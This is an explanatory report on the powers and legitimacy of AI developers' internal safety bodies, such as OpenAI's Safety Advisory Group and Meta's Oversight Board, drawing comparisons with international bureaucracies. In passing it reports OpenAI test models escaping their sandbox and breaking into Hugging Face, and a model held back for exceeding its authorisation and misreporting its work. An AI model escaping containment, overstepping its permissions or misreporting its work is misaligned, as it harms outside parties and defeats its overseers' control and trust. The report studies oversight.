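# The legitimacy and accountability of self-governing bodies inside AI developers

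## What the bodies are and what they can decide

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) mostly decide for themselves whether a new system is safe enough to train further, use in-house or sell. Since the late 2010s, several have set up groups to check these decisions: committees of employees, committees of directors, trusts, councils of outside experts, and associations of rival firms. A self-governing body is any group that one or more AI developers set up to review, advise on or decide matters of safety and ethics in their own work. Governments don't create these bodies and the public doesn't elect their members, but their judgements can affect people outside the company, for instance when a body clears the release of a model that can find security flaws in other people's software.

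The names of these bodies are a poor guide to their powers. An "ethics board" may be a working group of employees who meet when their other duties allow. Classifying the bodies by which of four powers they hold is more useful. The first is the power to advise, by giving an opinion that the decision-maker is free to ignore. The second is the power to delay a decision until someone has met a condition. The third is the power to forbid an action, so that the company can proceed only by breaking a contract or its own rules. The fourth is the power to appoint the people who hold the other powers.

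### The company behind the body

How much a body can do depends largely on the company around it. Shareholders own the company and elect its directors. The directors, meeting as the board, oversee the business and can hire and dismiss the chief executive. (The word "board" is therefore ambiguous in this subject. The board of directors governs the company; an ethics board or review board usually does not.)

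Directors owe a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to act with care and to put loyalty to the company and its shareholders ahead of their own interests. In an ordinary American business corporation, that loyalty is ultimately to the shareholders' financial interest. Directors still have room to be cautious, because courts seldom second-guess a business decision made in good faith and on reasonable information. Directors who hold back a dangerous product can also usually argue that a disaster would have cost the shareholders more. Caution is harder to justify when it would clearly benefit the public at the shareholders' expense.

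A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns with a stated public purpose and the interests of those affected. Anthropic is one, and so is OpenAI Group PBC, the company through which OpenAI runs its business. The form protects directors who put safety ahead of profit, but it does little to make directors do so. Under Delaware law, which governs both companies' charters, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over how directors strike this balance, so members of the public cannot.

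Founders and investors can normally undo the bodies a company sets up, because each body rests on a document that somebody has the power to change. Executives can dissolve a staff committee they created by memo with another memo, and directors can vote to close a board committee. A provision in the company's charter is harder to remove because directors and shareholders must usually both agree, but founders and large investors often hold enough votes and board seats to remove it. An arrangement is safer from them if someone else, such as an independent trustee, must consent to the change.

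### Six kinds of body

An internal review board or advisory group consists of the company's own people. OpenAI's is the Safety Advisory Group, which OpenAI promised in December 2023 in the first version of its Preparedness Framework, its policy on the most severe risks of its models. Executives pick the group's members, whom OpenAI (2025) describes as coming from different parts of the company.

A board of directors creates a safety committee from its own members. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee belongs to the board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and also covers the for-profit company.

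When a trust elects directors, the company writes the trust's voting rights into its charter, and the trustees use those rights to fill board seats. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, is an example.

An outside ethics council is a panel of experts invited from outside the company. Google's Advanced Technology External Advisory Council had eight members and planned to meet four times a year. Google shut it down one week after announcing it, amid opposition to some of its members (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023, *How to design an AI ethics board*).

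An outside adjudicator rules on individual disputes. Meta created its Oversight Board to rule on Facebook and Instagram content. The board's members work under contract for a separate company, which a Meta-funded trust finances.

An industry association is a body that rival firms set up together and govern as members. One example is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a May 2026 document that explains how the company meets its legal obligations, lists the Forum among the outside sources whose feedback OpenAI uses "where appropriate" when it assesses risk.

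| Body | Main power | Limit on that power |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Advise | Executives may decide without it |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Review decisions, which the board may then reverse | Depends on what executives report and on the board's willingness to act |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Appoint a majority of directors | Does not itself decide on releases |
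| Google's Advanced Technology External Advisory Council | Advise | Google could ignore or close it |
| Meta's Oversight Board | Forbid or require the removal of particular content | Has no say over the release of AI models |
| Frontier Model Forum | Advise | Each member decides on its own releases |

Few of these bodies can make decisions that bind the company. In 2023 Schuett and colleagues knew of only one ethics board that could, Meta's. More of them can delay a decision, but this power is harder to recognise, because a body with no formal veto can still have it if the detailed terms require the company to wait for its advice.

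### One release decision at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes three stages that a model goes through: research, internal deployment (OpenAI's employees use it for practical work) and external deployment (people and organisations outside OpenAI can use it). The model must pass a safety review to advance to the next stage. At each stage, OpenAI judges whether its protections, taken together, are sufficient for what the model can do and what it has access to. The Safety Advisory Group may review these judgments, under the oversight of the Safety and Security Committee.

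An older document, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), describes how the group works, and in May 2026 OpenAI still referred readers to the framework's appendix for details of how it governs deployment. Some of this may change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August 2026 that a revision was under way. A month earlier, OpenAI models under test had escaped their closed environment and broken into Hugging Face, another AI company.

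Suppose OpenAI is training a new flagship model that it hopes to sell. During research, its engineers keep the model in sandboxes, which are closed computing environments without live internet access, and monitor what it does. They rely on containment because they cannot yet be confident that the model is aligned, meaning that it will behave as people intend. If the model passes the safety review, employees start to use it. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, lists what the model can then reach, including the wider internet, the messaging service Slack, the company's code and its internal infrastructure. OpenAI now depends more heavily on alignment and on catching bad behaviour as it happens.

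Releasing a model to customers requires more paperwork. Under OpenAI's 2025 rules, staff first run automated tests of whether the model could help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks, or speeding up AI research. They then submit the results to the Safety Advisory Group in a Capabilities Report. The group may decide whether the model has crossed a danger threshold, or ask for a deeper investigation, such as trials with human experts.

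OpenAI uses two capability thresholds, "High" and "Critical". A model with High capability significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes, while one with Critical capability opens a new route without ready precedent. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A High model needs sufficient safeguards before release, and a Critical one needs them during development.

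If the model has crossed a threshold, the group also receives a Safeguards Report, which explains how the harm could occur, which safeguards are meant to prevent it, how well they work and how much risk remains. The group also considers the risk that other companies' models already pose. Under its own rules, OpenAI may lower its requirements if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. Doing so must not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and OpenAI must publicly acknowledge the change and remain more protective than the rival. The group can recommend release, request further tests of the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose better ones or narrower conditions of release.

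The recommendation goes to "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. This person makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. Leadership can also decide without the group's participation; in OpenAI's wording, the group cannot "filibuster". The group's requests for more tests therefore delay a release only as long as the chief executive allows. Above the chief executive, the Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and require reports, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course.

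In May 2026, OpenAI added a firmer-sounding rule that it does not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels until further safeguards have reduced that risk. The company also records why it considers the risk acceptable, drawing on the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations. The rule is worth having because others can later examine the written reasons. But under the 2025 procedure, the chief executive or a designee again judges what counts as acceptable. Leadership also has final authority below the board over changes to the Preparedness Framework, and it appoints the group's members and chair.

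In 2025 every model covered by the Preparedness Framework went to the Safety Advisory Group before deployment. The November 2026 description covers a wider range of decisions, including those made during research, but under it the group only "may" review them. The word "may" could simply reflect the larger number of decisions, most of them minor. It could also give whoever refers cases to the group some control over which ones the group sees.

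The procedure produced two decisions in September 2026. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI classed its Astra model as Critical for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level, and required stronger safeguards. Later that month it held back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and for how it reports its work to users. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports this reason, but not whether the advisory group, the chief executive or the board committee made the decision. Anyone trying to work out which body has real influence needs that information.

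In November 2026, OpenAI also began letting four outside organisations that study AI models (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) evaluate alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company, as described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

### Five design choices

Schuett and colleagues define an ethics board as any collective body intended to promote an organisation's ethical behaviour. They wrote their paper for companies that want to set one up, and they divide the task into five choices: responsibilities, legal structure, membership, decision-making and resources. The same list can also guide questions about a body that already exists.

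A body's responsibilities cover what it is for, what it may do and what it must do. Schuett and colleagues discuss six possible responsibilities for an ethics board: advising the board of directors, overseeing the release of models and research, supporting risk assessments, reviewing how the company manages risk in general, interpreting its ethical principles, and receiving reports from whistleblowers. Giving the ethics board more tasks does not always make the company safer. Other teams may assess risks less thoroughly if they assume that the ethics board will catch their mistakes. If the board then has time for only a quick check, the company could end up worse off.

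The main structural choice is whether the body is part of the company or a separate legal entity that has a contract with it. Employees on an internal body can get information more easily and understand how the company works. But they are more exposed to reprisals if they argue for unwelcome measures, and senior management or the directors can disband the body at will. An external body can hold the company to a contract, but it cannot physically stop a release, and the worst legal consequence for the company is liability for the breach. Schuett and colleagues expect few companies to accept an external body with binding powers, because it would limit the companies' own power.

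Membership covers who appoints members, how they leave, how many there are, what they know and how much time they give. The boards in the 2023 paper ranged from eight members at Google to 22 on Meta's Oversight Board. The AETHER Committee, which advises Microsoft's leadership on AI, had 20. Schuett and colleagues argue that a company should not be able to remove members for the substance of their decisions. Members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group have weak protection against this because they serve one-year terms, and the executives whose plans they review decide whether to reappoint them.

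The rules a body uses to make decisions change the outcomes. A body that needs a very large majority to act will tend not to act, and one that can meet only when the company asks cannot respond to an emergency. In the Safety Advisory Group, the chair, whom leadership also appoints, makes any final decision the group needs, so a majority of members cannot be sure of getting its way. The most important rule is whether the company must follow the result. If it doesn't have to, Schuett and colleagues point to other forms of pressure, such as publishing the advice or resigning. In 2022, nine of the eleven members of an ethics board at Axon, which makes Tasers and other police equipment, resigned after the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them.

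Limits on money or time can leave a body unable to carry out a broad mandate. Axon's board met officially twice a year, with occasional contact in between. That may be enough to comment on a policy, but it is hardly enough to examine a complex system before release. Serious work requires pay, but members who depend on that pay may find it harder to oppose the company that provides it. OpenAI's leadership is responsible for resourcing the work under its Preparedness Framework, and the company's Safety Advisory Group may seek independent expert opinion on the evidence staff give it.

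## What legitimacy means, and why international bureaucracies are a useful comparison

A company's rules can tell employees which group must review a new model. They can't settle why anyone should accept what the group decides. That depends on the group's legitimacy, a word with two meanings. Normative legitimacy is a body's actual right to decide and be heeded, judged by reasons. Perceived legitimacy is the belief of staff, users, governments or the public that a body has that right. (Sociologists study the belief, so some writers call it sociological legitimacy.)

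People's beliefs about whether a body has the right to govern can be wrong. If a company exaggerates how independent its review board is, employees may defer to the board even though it has no good claim to their deference. A well-designed board can also lack recognition it deserves if nobody outside the company believes the company's description of it.

"Heeded" here means more than "obeyed", because most of the bodies in AI companies can only advise. Executives owe a legitimate advisory body a serious hearing, and a reason if they reject its advice. If a legitimate body has a veto, they owe it compliance.

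A legitimate body has a right to be heeded even when it makes a mistake. *The politics of legitimacy* (2010) attributes to Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane, two theorists of global institutions, the view that people subject to a legitimate institution should treat its rules as worthy of compliance regardless of their content. Suppose a board safety committee tells a product manager to hold back a release, and she thinks it has misread the test results. If the committee is legitimate, its decision gives her a reason to wait anyway. If she waits only when she agrees, she is relying on her own judgement and the committee has no authority over her. Buchanan and Keohane deny this right to institutions that violate basic human rights.

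The political scientist Steven Bernstein (2011), in *Legitimacy in intergovernmental and non-state global governance*, also stresses that people under a legitimate authority let its decisions replace their own evaluation. He defines political legitimacy as a community's acceptance and justification of shared rule. He deliberately joins the two meanings because people's reasons for accepting a rule overlap with the reasons others give for why they should. For a company's review board, keeping the meanings apart is safer, because the company can use publicity to strengthen people's belief that the board is legitimate without improving the board's actual claim to legitimacy.

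### Legality, power, trust, popularity and effectiveness

A lawful act can still seem illegitimate to the people it affects. At the Copenhagen climate conference in 2009, a few governments negotiated an accord among themselves, as international law allows. Bernstein writes that many other governments considered it illegitimate. In their view, the Americans and the Chinese had mostly settled it in private, without the openness and consultation that United Nations negotiations are supposed to have. Staff may react similarly if directors close a safety committee by a valid vote.

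Power is the ability to get one's way. Someone who steals the credentials for a company's release system has the power to stop a launch but no right to do so. Google's external council may have had a right to be heard, but it could not prevent Google from closing it after a week.

Trust is confidence that someone will act honestly or competently. METR is one of the outside organisations now evaluating models from inside OpenAI. A customer can trust METR to report its findings accurately without thinking that it has a right to decide what OpenAI releases. People can also accept a court's right to rule while doubting that a particular judge is any good.

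A committee that delays a product customers are waiting for will probably be unpopular, but that doesn't weaken its right to order the delay. This can make protests hard to interpret. The people who opposed members of Google's council may have disliked those members. They may also have thought that a council with such members had no standing to advise on ethics, and only that objection concerns legitimacy.

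Legitimacy is different from effectiveness, although the two are easy to confuse because good results help to justify a body. The Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty, set emission targets for industrialised countries. Critics called it weak and ineffective, and the United States refused to ratify it. Yet officials and delegates to the climate negotiations still regarded it as legitimate when Bernstein interviewed them. Even a delegate from the US State Department didn't question this, and said only that the United States could legitimately choose not to join. People who work on a treaty aren't a random sample of those it affects, but their answers show that someone can be disappointed in a body and still accept its authority.

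### Why people comply

Perceived legitimacy matters because it changes how people behave. *Legitimacy and Authority in International Politics* (Hurd, 1999) distinguishes three reasons why anyone might obey a rule: coercion, self-interest and legitimacy. Hurd defines legitimacy as an actor's belief that it ought to obey a rule or institution, which this report calls perceived legitimacy. The belief may come from what the rule requires, or from who made it and how.

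A review group might tell an engineering team to spend two more weeks testing a model. If the engineers comply because they fear dismissal, they are being coerced. Hurd expects a system that relies on coercion to spend heavily on surveillance and to get little compliance when nobody is watching, so these engineers might skip any test that leaves no record. If they comply because thorough testing protects them from blame, they are acting from self-interest and will reconsider when their incentives change, perhaps when a rival announces a launch date. If they think the group has a right to ask for the tests, they run them without weighing the pros and cons each time, and they would feel a need to justify skipping one.

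Threats also work by appealing to people's interests, so Hurd separates coercion from self-interest by their effects. Coercion leaves people worse off than they were before, while following their self-interest leaves them better off than any other available choice would.

Establishing legitimacy takes more effort at first than threatening people, but it reduces the need for enforcement later. Hurd cites the political scientists Robert Dahl and Charles Lindblom, who thought that legitimacy helps most in organisations that need loyalty, discretion and careful judgement. Safety review is this kind of work, because reviewers depend on engineers to volunteer worrying results that the reviewers wouldn't have known to ask for, and threats are a poor way to get those results.

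Observers can't tell from compliance alone why someone complied, because all three reasons lead to the same behaviour. When OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, for example, executives may have accepted their safety reviewers' judgement as settling the matter, feared a regulator, or calculated that an unreliable model would cost them more than a delay. The company's public explanation is compatible with any of these.

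Hurd considers five kinds of evidence of legitimacy and thinks none of them conclusive. Researchers can look at how often actors comply, the reasons they give for complying, and the excuses they give when they don't. They can also ask whether powerful actors defend an institution under threat, and whether the order they observe would make sense without legitimacy. Excuses may be the most useful evidence for studying AI developers, because a company that describes a breach as a permitted exception concedes that the rule applies to it. If OpenAI lowers its safety requirements in response to a rival, the public acknowledgement it has promised would be evidence of this kind. The statement could still be insincere, so researchers would need internal records to check it.

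A body can acquire legitimacy after a bad start. Hurd thinks most social structures begin in coercion or self-interest and may gain other support later. A company might set up a review board for the publicity and find after some years that its staff take the board's findings seriously.

### How bureaucracies gain authority

International organisations have little coercive force of their own, so they are useful for studying authority that rests on something else. In *The Politics, Power, and Pathologies of International Organizations*, Michael Barnett and Martha Finnemore (1999) asked how bodies such as the World Bank and the United Nations refugee agency (UNHCR) gain influence over the states that created them. They argued that these organisations develop aims of their own and can fail repeatedly without anyone closing them. Many scholars at the time instead treated the organisations as instruments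 that states use to solve shared problems, and assumed that states would abandon any that performed badly.

Their explanation begins with the sociologist Max Weber, who described a bureaucracy as an organization that works by general rules, divides work among trained specialists, and attaches authority to offices instead of individuals. People in modern societies tend to regard this way of working as right in itself, so most will accept "those are the rules" as an answer from an official, even if grudgingly. Specialists also know things that the politicians above them do not, so they end up shaping policy as well as carrying it out.

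*Rules for the World* (Barnett and Finnemore, 2004) distinguishes four sources of authority. Rational-legal authority comes from following impersonal rules. Delegated authority comes from states that give an organisation a task. Moral authority comes from standing for widely shared values, and expert authority comes from specialised knowledge. The UN refugee agency, UNHCR, can claim all four, since it applies refugee law under a mandate from states, acts for people in danger and has long experience of relief work.

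Organisations of this kind present themselves, in the words of the 1999 article, "as not exercising power but instead as serving others". Their influence depends on others accepting this. United Nations officials therefore work hard to show that they are not a tool of any great power. The World Bank's reputation for neutral expertise gave it far more influence over development policy than its share of aid money would suggest.

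These organisations exercise power partly by classifying people and things. UNHCR's definition of a refugee influences who receives protection. Its officials also came to see refugees as powerless by definition, and so as people they did not have to consult about being sent home. OpenAI's safety procedure also depends on categories. The Safety Advisory Group formally only advises, but it can shape what happens to a model by labelling it High or Critical.

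Barnett and Finnemore end *Rules for the World* by asking whether international organisations deserve their authority, and they distinguish two grounds for thinking so. Procedural legitimacy comes from how a body is set up and reaches its decisions. Substantive legitimacy comes from what it achieves and whether that fits the values of those affected. The elections that the United Nations has organised in countries recovering from war show that a body can do well on one ground and badly on the other. Elections are a highly respected procedure, and officials came to treat holding one as a sign that a mission had succeeded. In Bosnia, Barnett and Finnemore write, elections ratified the ethnic cleansing that outside powers had intervened to prevent.

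### How bureaucracies defeat their own purposes

Barnett and Finnemore call this kind of failure a pathology, meaning behaviour that comes from an organisation's own bureaucratic culture and undermines its stated mission. They describe five mechanisms. Rules can become ends in themselves, as with the elections. Officials can apply a general formula where it does not fit, and departments with different outlooks can pull policy in contradictory directions. The other two, insulation and the normalisation of deviance, matter most for bodies that review safety.

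An insulated organisation gets little feedback from outside and develops its own picture of the world. Barnett and Finnemore cite James Ferguson's study of the World Bank in Lesotho, which found that the bank's description of the country bore little resemblance to the facts. The country in the bank's report had exactly the problems that the bank knew how to solve, and the projects that followed had a record of failure. Barnett and Finnemore argue that the bank was insulated because many of its staff were economists with similar training and because success in development is hard to measure. As a result, nothing forced the bank to correct its picture.

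A safety review group could become insulated in the same way. If its members share a background and rely on tests they already know how to run, they will mostly find the dangers those tests can detect. They also get little feedback, because nothing happens when a review succeeds or when they miss a danger and the company is lucky.

Normalisation of deviance is the process by which exceptions to a rule become routine. The sociologist Diane Vaughan identified it in her study of the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster. Officials first bend a rule after deciding that doing so is safe in one case. When nothing goes wrong, they do it again, and eventually they stop seeing it as an exception. New staff may never learn that anyone thought the practice dangerous.

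Barnett and Finnemore suggest that this happened at UNHCR. Before 1980 the agency treated sending refugees home as one of three lasting solutions, along with settling them in the country that had first taken them in or in a third country. In its discussions, it insisted that any return had to be safe and voluntary, because international law prohibits forcing refugees back into danger. Over the following years, the agency began to weigh this principle against other goals, such as building peace, in its manuals and resolutions. It gradually lowered its standards, and refugees returned against their will more often.

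The evidence for this reading is only suggestive. In 1999 Barnett and Finnemore knew of no study of the normalisation of deviance in international organisations, and they offered UNHCR as an example that came to mind. Their later book covers the agency at length, but it is an interpretive history and doesn't try to rule out other causes. An obvious alternative is that governments that wanted the refugees gone put pressure on the agency. Barnett and Finnemore note that its regional offices were more willing to risk returning refugees when this would satisfy member states.

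If a safety group at an AI company became more lenient, the cause would be similarly unclear. Its habits might have drifted, or the chief executive might have wanted the release. The remedy depends on the cause, since good records can correct drifting habits but do little for reviewers who fear for their positions. The one-year terms on OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group could worsen both problems, because they weaken members' protection and because departing members take with them the memory of why a standard was strict. OpenAI records why it considers a risk acceptable, which should at least help with the lost memory.

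### The case for the comparison

Barnett and Finnemore limited their argument to organisations that states create, because the work on bureaucracy they used deals mainly with public administration. Applying their argument to AI developers therefore requires some justification. The case for doing so is that both kinds of organisation carry out delegated tasks, claim expertise, have a mission on behalf of humanity, and affect people outside the organisation.

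OpenAI's board delegates safety oversight to a committee, much as states delegate the protection of refugees to UNHCR. But the board can only delegate authority it has, which covers the company's employees and not, for example, a hospital whose software flaws the company's model might expose. Bernstein (2004), in *The Elusive Basis of Legitimacy in Global Governance*, describes a similar limit for international organisations. Many of them were widely accepted because, like ordinary bureaucracies, they had narrow, specific mandates, but they resemble bureaucracies less when their decisions affect other areas of policy. A group that a company set up to check its products has moved well beyond a narrow mandate if it now advises on how much risk of a biological attack is tolerable.

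The similarity in expertise is closer. Few people outside OpenAI can test its unreleased models, so its reviewers know things that ministers and journalists do not. But their expertise supports only part of what they decide. Specialists can estimate how much a model would help someone carry out a cyberattack, but how much of that risk other people should bear is a question of values. Weber thought values usually lie behind the functional purposes of a bureaucracy, and a technical-sounding phrase like "acceptable risk" can hide them.

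OpenAI and Anthropic both say they develop AI for the benefit of humanity. This gives their review bodies a claim to moral authority, like that of United Nations officials who say they represent the international community. It also puts them at risk of making the mistake UNHCR made with refugees, which was to act on people's behalf without asking them.

The effects on outsiders matter most to the argument. According to the all-affected principle in democratic theory, people should have a say in decisions that affect them. Terry Macdonald, in *The All-Affected Principle and Global Political Legitimacy*, treats it as a principle for sharing power inside governing institutions and contrasts it with an ethical principle about what powerful decision-makers should consider. A public benefit corporation satisfies only the ethical principle, because its directors must weigh the interests of those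 affected but need not give them a say in the decision.

A review group inside an AI developer may need legitimacy even though it doesn't govern the public. Bernstein's definition of political legitimacy concerns institutions that claim a right to govern, and no such group claims a right to command the public. In this respect, the group is like a carmaker's safety engineers, who affect pedestrians without governing them. But people can leave those engineers to their work partly because governments set safety standards and can order recalls. AI developers still make most release decisions themselves, so a review group may be the last check before a risk reaches people who never agreed to take it. As the law takes over more of these decisions, the group will become more like the carmaker's engineers and have less need for its own claim to legitimacy.

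### Where the comparison weakens

States join an international organisation by consenting to a treaty, and Bernstein treats this consent as the baseline for its legitimacy. Nobody outside OpenAI consented to its Safety Advisory Group. Bernstein's work is useful here because he also studied private bodies, comparing the Kyoto Protocol with the members of the ISEAL Alliance, an umbrella organisation for groups that set standards for products such as timber, fish, coffee and cocoa. Most of these groups emerged after governments had failed to act, and state authority is only one possible basis for their legitimacy. Bernstein observes that private bodies in this field face far stricter demands for democratic and deliberative procedures than state-led bodies do. AI developers should probably expect the same. Their legitimacy may be even harder to establish, because people harmed by a released model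 can't opt out the way a shopper can ignore a label on a packet of coffee.

The profit motive is another difficulty for the comparison. An international secretariat answers to many governments that often disagree, which probably leaves its officials some room to pursue their own aims. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group answers to one chief executive, whose company earns money from the models under review. Barnett and Finnemore's central claim, that bureaucracies become partly independent of their creators, may therefore not hold for such a group. It could be simply its creator's instrument, a view they rejected for international organisations. They think an organisation's independence should be investigated case by case, and the best evidence would be a dispute in which reviewers prevailed over the executives who appoint them.

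International bureaucracies also keep secrets, so the difference between them and companies here is more one of degree. Barnett and Finnemore cite an observer who found that the United Nations had arranged its "lessons learned" conferences after its mission in Somalia so that nothing damaging to its record could come out. Companies have a further reason for secrecy because the law protects their commercial information. Some of that information is also dangerous to publish, such as a detailed account of how a model breaks into computers. But secrecy forces outsiders to judge a review body largely by the company's own description, and the climate negotiations suggest that people resent decisions made in secret. Bernstein reports that delegates in Cancún, the year after the Copenhagen talks, gave a standing ovation when the president of the talks stressed that the process had been and would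 remain transparent and inclusive.

Barnett and Finnemore partly blame insulation, one of the bureaucratic pathologies they describe, on a lack of competition. AI developers do compete, and one with a wasteful sales department loses business to better-run rivals. But customers choose among models and see little of the reviews behind them, so competition doesn't give reviewers the feedback they lack. It also increases the pressure to release, because a company that reviews carelessly can reach the market sooner and may face no consequences unless something goes visibly wrong. OpenAI's rule on lowering its requirements after a rival's release allows some of that pressure to influence the review itself.

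### Which parts of the theory carry over

The account of pathologies carries over best because it depends on rules, specialists and poor feedback, all of which a company can have regardless of who founded it or why. It suits bodies with settled routines, such as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group with its thresholds and standard reports. It is less useful for a panel that meets as rarely as Axon's did, and no use for Google's council, which did not last long enough to develop routines. Barnett and Finnemore also argue that bureaucratic culture makes these failures more likely, not certain, so an investigator can use the theory to decide where to look but not to prove that a particular group has failed.

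The four sources of authority also describe what review bodies claim for themselves, though delegation extends only to the company's own staff. The consent of states does not carry over, and Bernstein's approach is the best available substitute. He argues that the requirements for legitimacy depend on the communities that must accept an institution and on the norms already established in its field, so there is no universal list. In his examples, business audiences may value efficiency and fairness in the marketplace, while civil society organisations care more about participation and transparency. The audiences of an AI developer's review group differ too. Engineers may respect the group for its technical skill, while a government may want to see its evidence, so acceptance by one audience is weak evidence of acceptance by another.

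Bernstein aims to explain how people come to accept certain justifications, not which ones they ought to accept, so his approach helps more with perceived legitimacy than with normative legitimacy. It also requires deciding whose acceptance counts. He starts with those who make the rules and those over whom they claim authority, then notes that rules often affect a wider community. For OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, the first set of people includes the company's executives and employees, and the wider community includes anyone a released model could harm.

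## Procedural legitimacy: how a body decides

*Just International Normative Structure* (Choe, 2012) argues that an international institution is legitimate only if it substantially respects due process and formal equality. These require impartial judgement, openness, fair dealing, a way to have decisions reviewed, and the same rules for everyone in the same position. Choe points out that American banks lending to poor customers must obey laws on predatory lending, disclosure and discrimination, but no comparable body of law protects poor countries when the World Bank attaches conditions to their loans. Choe also complains that international institutions operate much like private businesses that answer only to their shareholders. AI developers are private businesses, so this criticism applies to them at least as well.

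Procedural legitimacy for a body that reviews AI has seven components that an outsider can check: a mandate fixed in advance, standards the company cannot change at will, a hearing for those affected, impartial members, published reasons, consistent treatment of like cases, and review of mistakes. Each should give people a reason to heed a decision they dislike. If a review board ordered the delay in the earlier example, these components should give the product manager reasons to heed it despite disagreeing.

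If the board's mandate covered a type of launch before an employee planned one, she knows that nobody invented the review to stop her. She has less assurance if an executive chooses which launches the board sees. Fixed standards also help, because the rule that delays her launch will apply to the chief executive's favourite project too. The company may have written the standards itself, as long as it can't rewrite them whenever they become inconvenient.

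A hearing lets her correct errors of fact, and it shows her that the board knew her side when it decided. The people whom the product might harm need a hearing for the same reasons, though they are harder to find and the company can't show them everything. Impartiality matters because she can't see into the members' heads. If they gain from the delay, perhaps because they run a competing project, she can't tell whether the evidence or their interest produced it. (Who should sit on the body is a further question, since impartial people can still be ignorant of the lives they affect.)

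When a board publishes its reasons, people affected by a decision can check whether it follows from the standard and contest specific points. They can also check for consistency. If the board cleared a similar product last year, for example, they can ask what has changed. Outsiders can make few such checks on OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee because it is secretive. A board can withhold details that would help an attacker and still publish the rest of its reasoning.

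Finally, a mistaken decision is easier to accept if somebody can correct it later. Mistaken delays are easier to correct than mistaken approvals, because the board can lift a delay next month but may be unable to undo the harm from a model it should have held back.

A body can lack one of these components and still have some claim to be heeded. Similarly, for Buchanan and Keohane, the more of their criteria a global institution satisfies, the stronger its claim. Their criteria are respect for basic human rights, benefits that alternatives would not provide, and conduct that matches the institution's stated aims, along with conditions on transparency and accountability. Choe objects that nothing on this list directly requires impartiality or fair dealing.

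### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board has most of the seven components in writing, so it is a good test of how much they achieve. Meta, then called Facebook, published the board's charter in 2019, and the board began work in 2020. Under the charter, users who have exhausted the company's own appeals can take a case to the board, and the company can also refer cases. A panel of members hears statements from both sides and decides whether the company followed its content policies and values, with attention to human rights norms. The board publishes its decisions and treats earlier ones as highly persuasive in similar cases. Meta must carry out a ruling unless doing so would break the law, and it can't change the charter alone.

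The Oversight Board issues three kinds of binding case decision, according to its *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions*. In a standard decision, the board reviews in depth whether Meta was right to remove a post or leave it up. In an expedited decision, it reviews this quickly because the post could have urgent consequences offline. A summary decision covers a post on which Meta reversed its decision after the board selected the case. This last category suggests that selection alone can sometimes lead Meta to correct a mistake.

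The board's rulings on particular posts bind Meta. In one 2026 case, the board required Meta to remove an AI-generated video that bullied a young Muslim woman by manipulating her likeness. In another, it upheld Meta's decision to leave up a post accusing a Filipino politician of corruption. The board can also recommend changes to the rules that apply to everyone, but Meta may decline them. When it considered two videos of sexual harassment on buses in India and Brazil, for example, the board recommended that Meta widen its exceptions for posts that raise awareness. Meta can also ask the board for a policy advisory opinion on a broader question, which is also not binding.

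By July 2026, the board had issued more than 200 decisions and more than 300 recommendations. *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026) reports that Meta has adopted about 75 percent of the recommendations "either whole or in part", by the board's own count. Adoption "in part" can mean that a company took the easy part of a recommendation and dropped the rest. Social Media Today's *Meta reaffirms funding for Oversight Board* leaves out both qualifications and says that Meta has implemented 75 percent. Meta's own figure counts responses, which can be refusals. *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026) reports that the company had responded to 326 recommendations by the end of 2025.

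The trust that funds the board keeps Meta from cutting off the money after a ruling it dislikes, but Meta decides whether to add more. In 2024 it committed at least $30 million a year for three years. In April 2026, according to Social Media Today, the newsletter Platformer reported that Meta had considered ending its funding and abandoning the model. A month later the board announced another $13 million, which will secure its operations through 2028, according to CNA's *Meta commits $13 million in additional funding for oversight board until 2028*. That sum is less than half of one year's funding under the 2024 pledge, so the board may have to shrink unless the trust has reserves.

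### The dispute over the board's remit

In January 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, began dismantling the company's American fact-checking operation and eased its restrictions on posts about immigration and gender identity. He argued that earlier moderation had led to "too much censorship". Meta replaced the fact-checkers with Community Notes, which lets users add context to each other's posts. Many people saw the changes as an attempt to please the incoming Trump administration.

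The board could not stop any of this because the new rules were policy, on which it can only advise. In April 2025 it rebuked Meta for acting "hastily". It later took on a policy advisory opinion about expanding Community Notes to other countries. In September 2026, when Meta planned to test the system in 16 Latin American countries, the board saw benefits for free expression but warned of risks, as FinanzNachrichten.de (2026) reported.

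Critics can argue that the board has binding power only where Meta has little to lose. The board decides about three cases a month for platforms with billions of users, while Meta can still rewrite the policies that govern every other post. The board seems to feel this constraint. Dawn reported in December 2025 that the board's review of its first five years admitted to frustrations but also claimed to have won more transparency and respect for human rights.

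A defender can reply that courts also decide single cases under laws that others write, and few people think this makes them illegitimate. The reply has some force, but users can't replace the people at Meta who write its content policies the way voters can replace legislators. Meta is also a party to every case. If the board loses an argument about policy, nobody else in the system represents the users.

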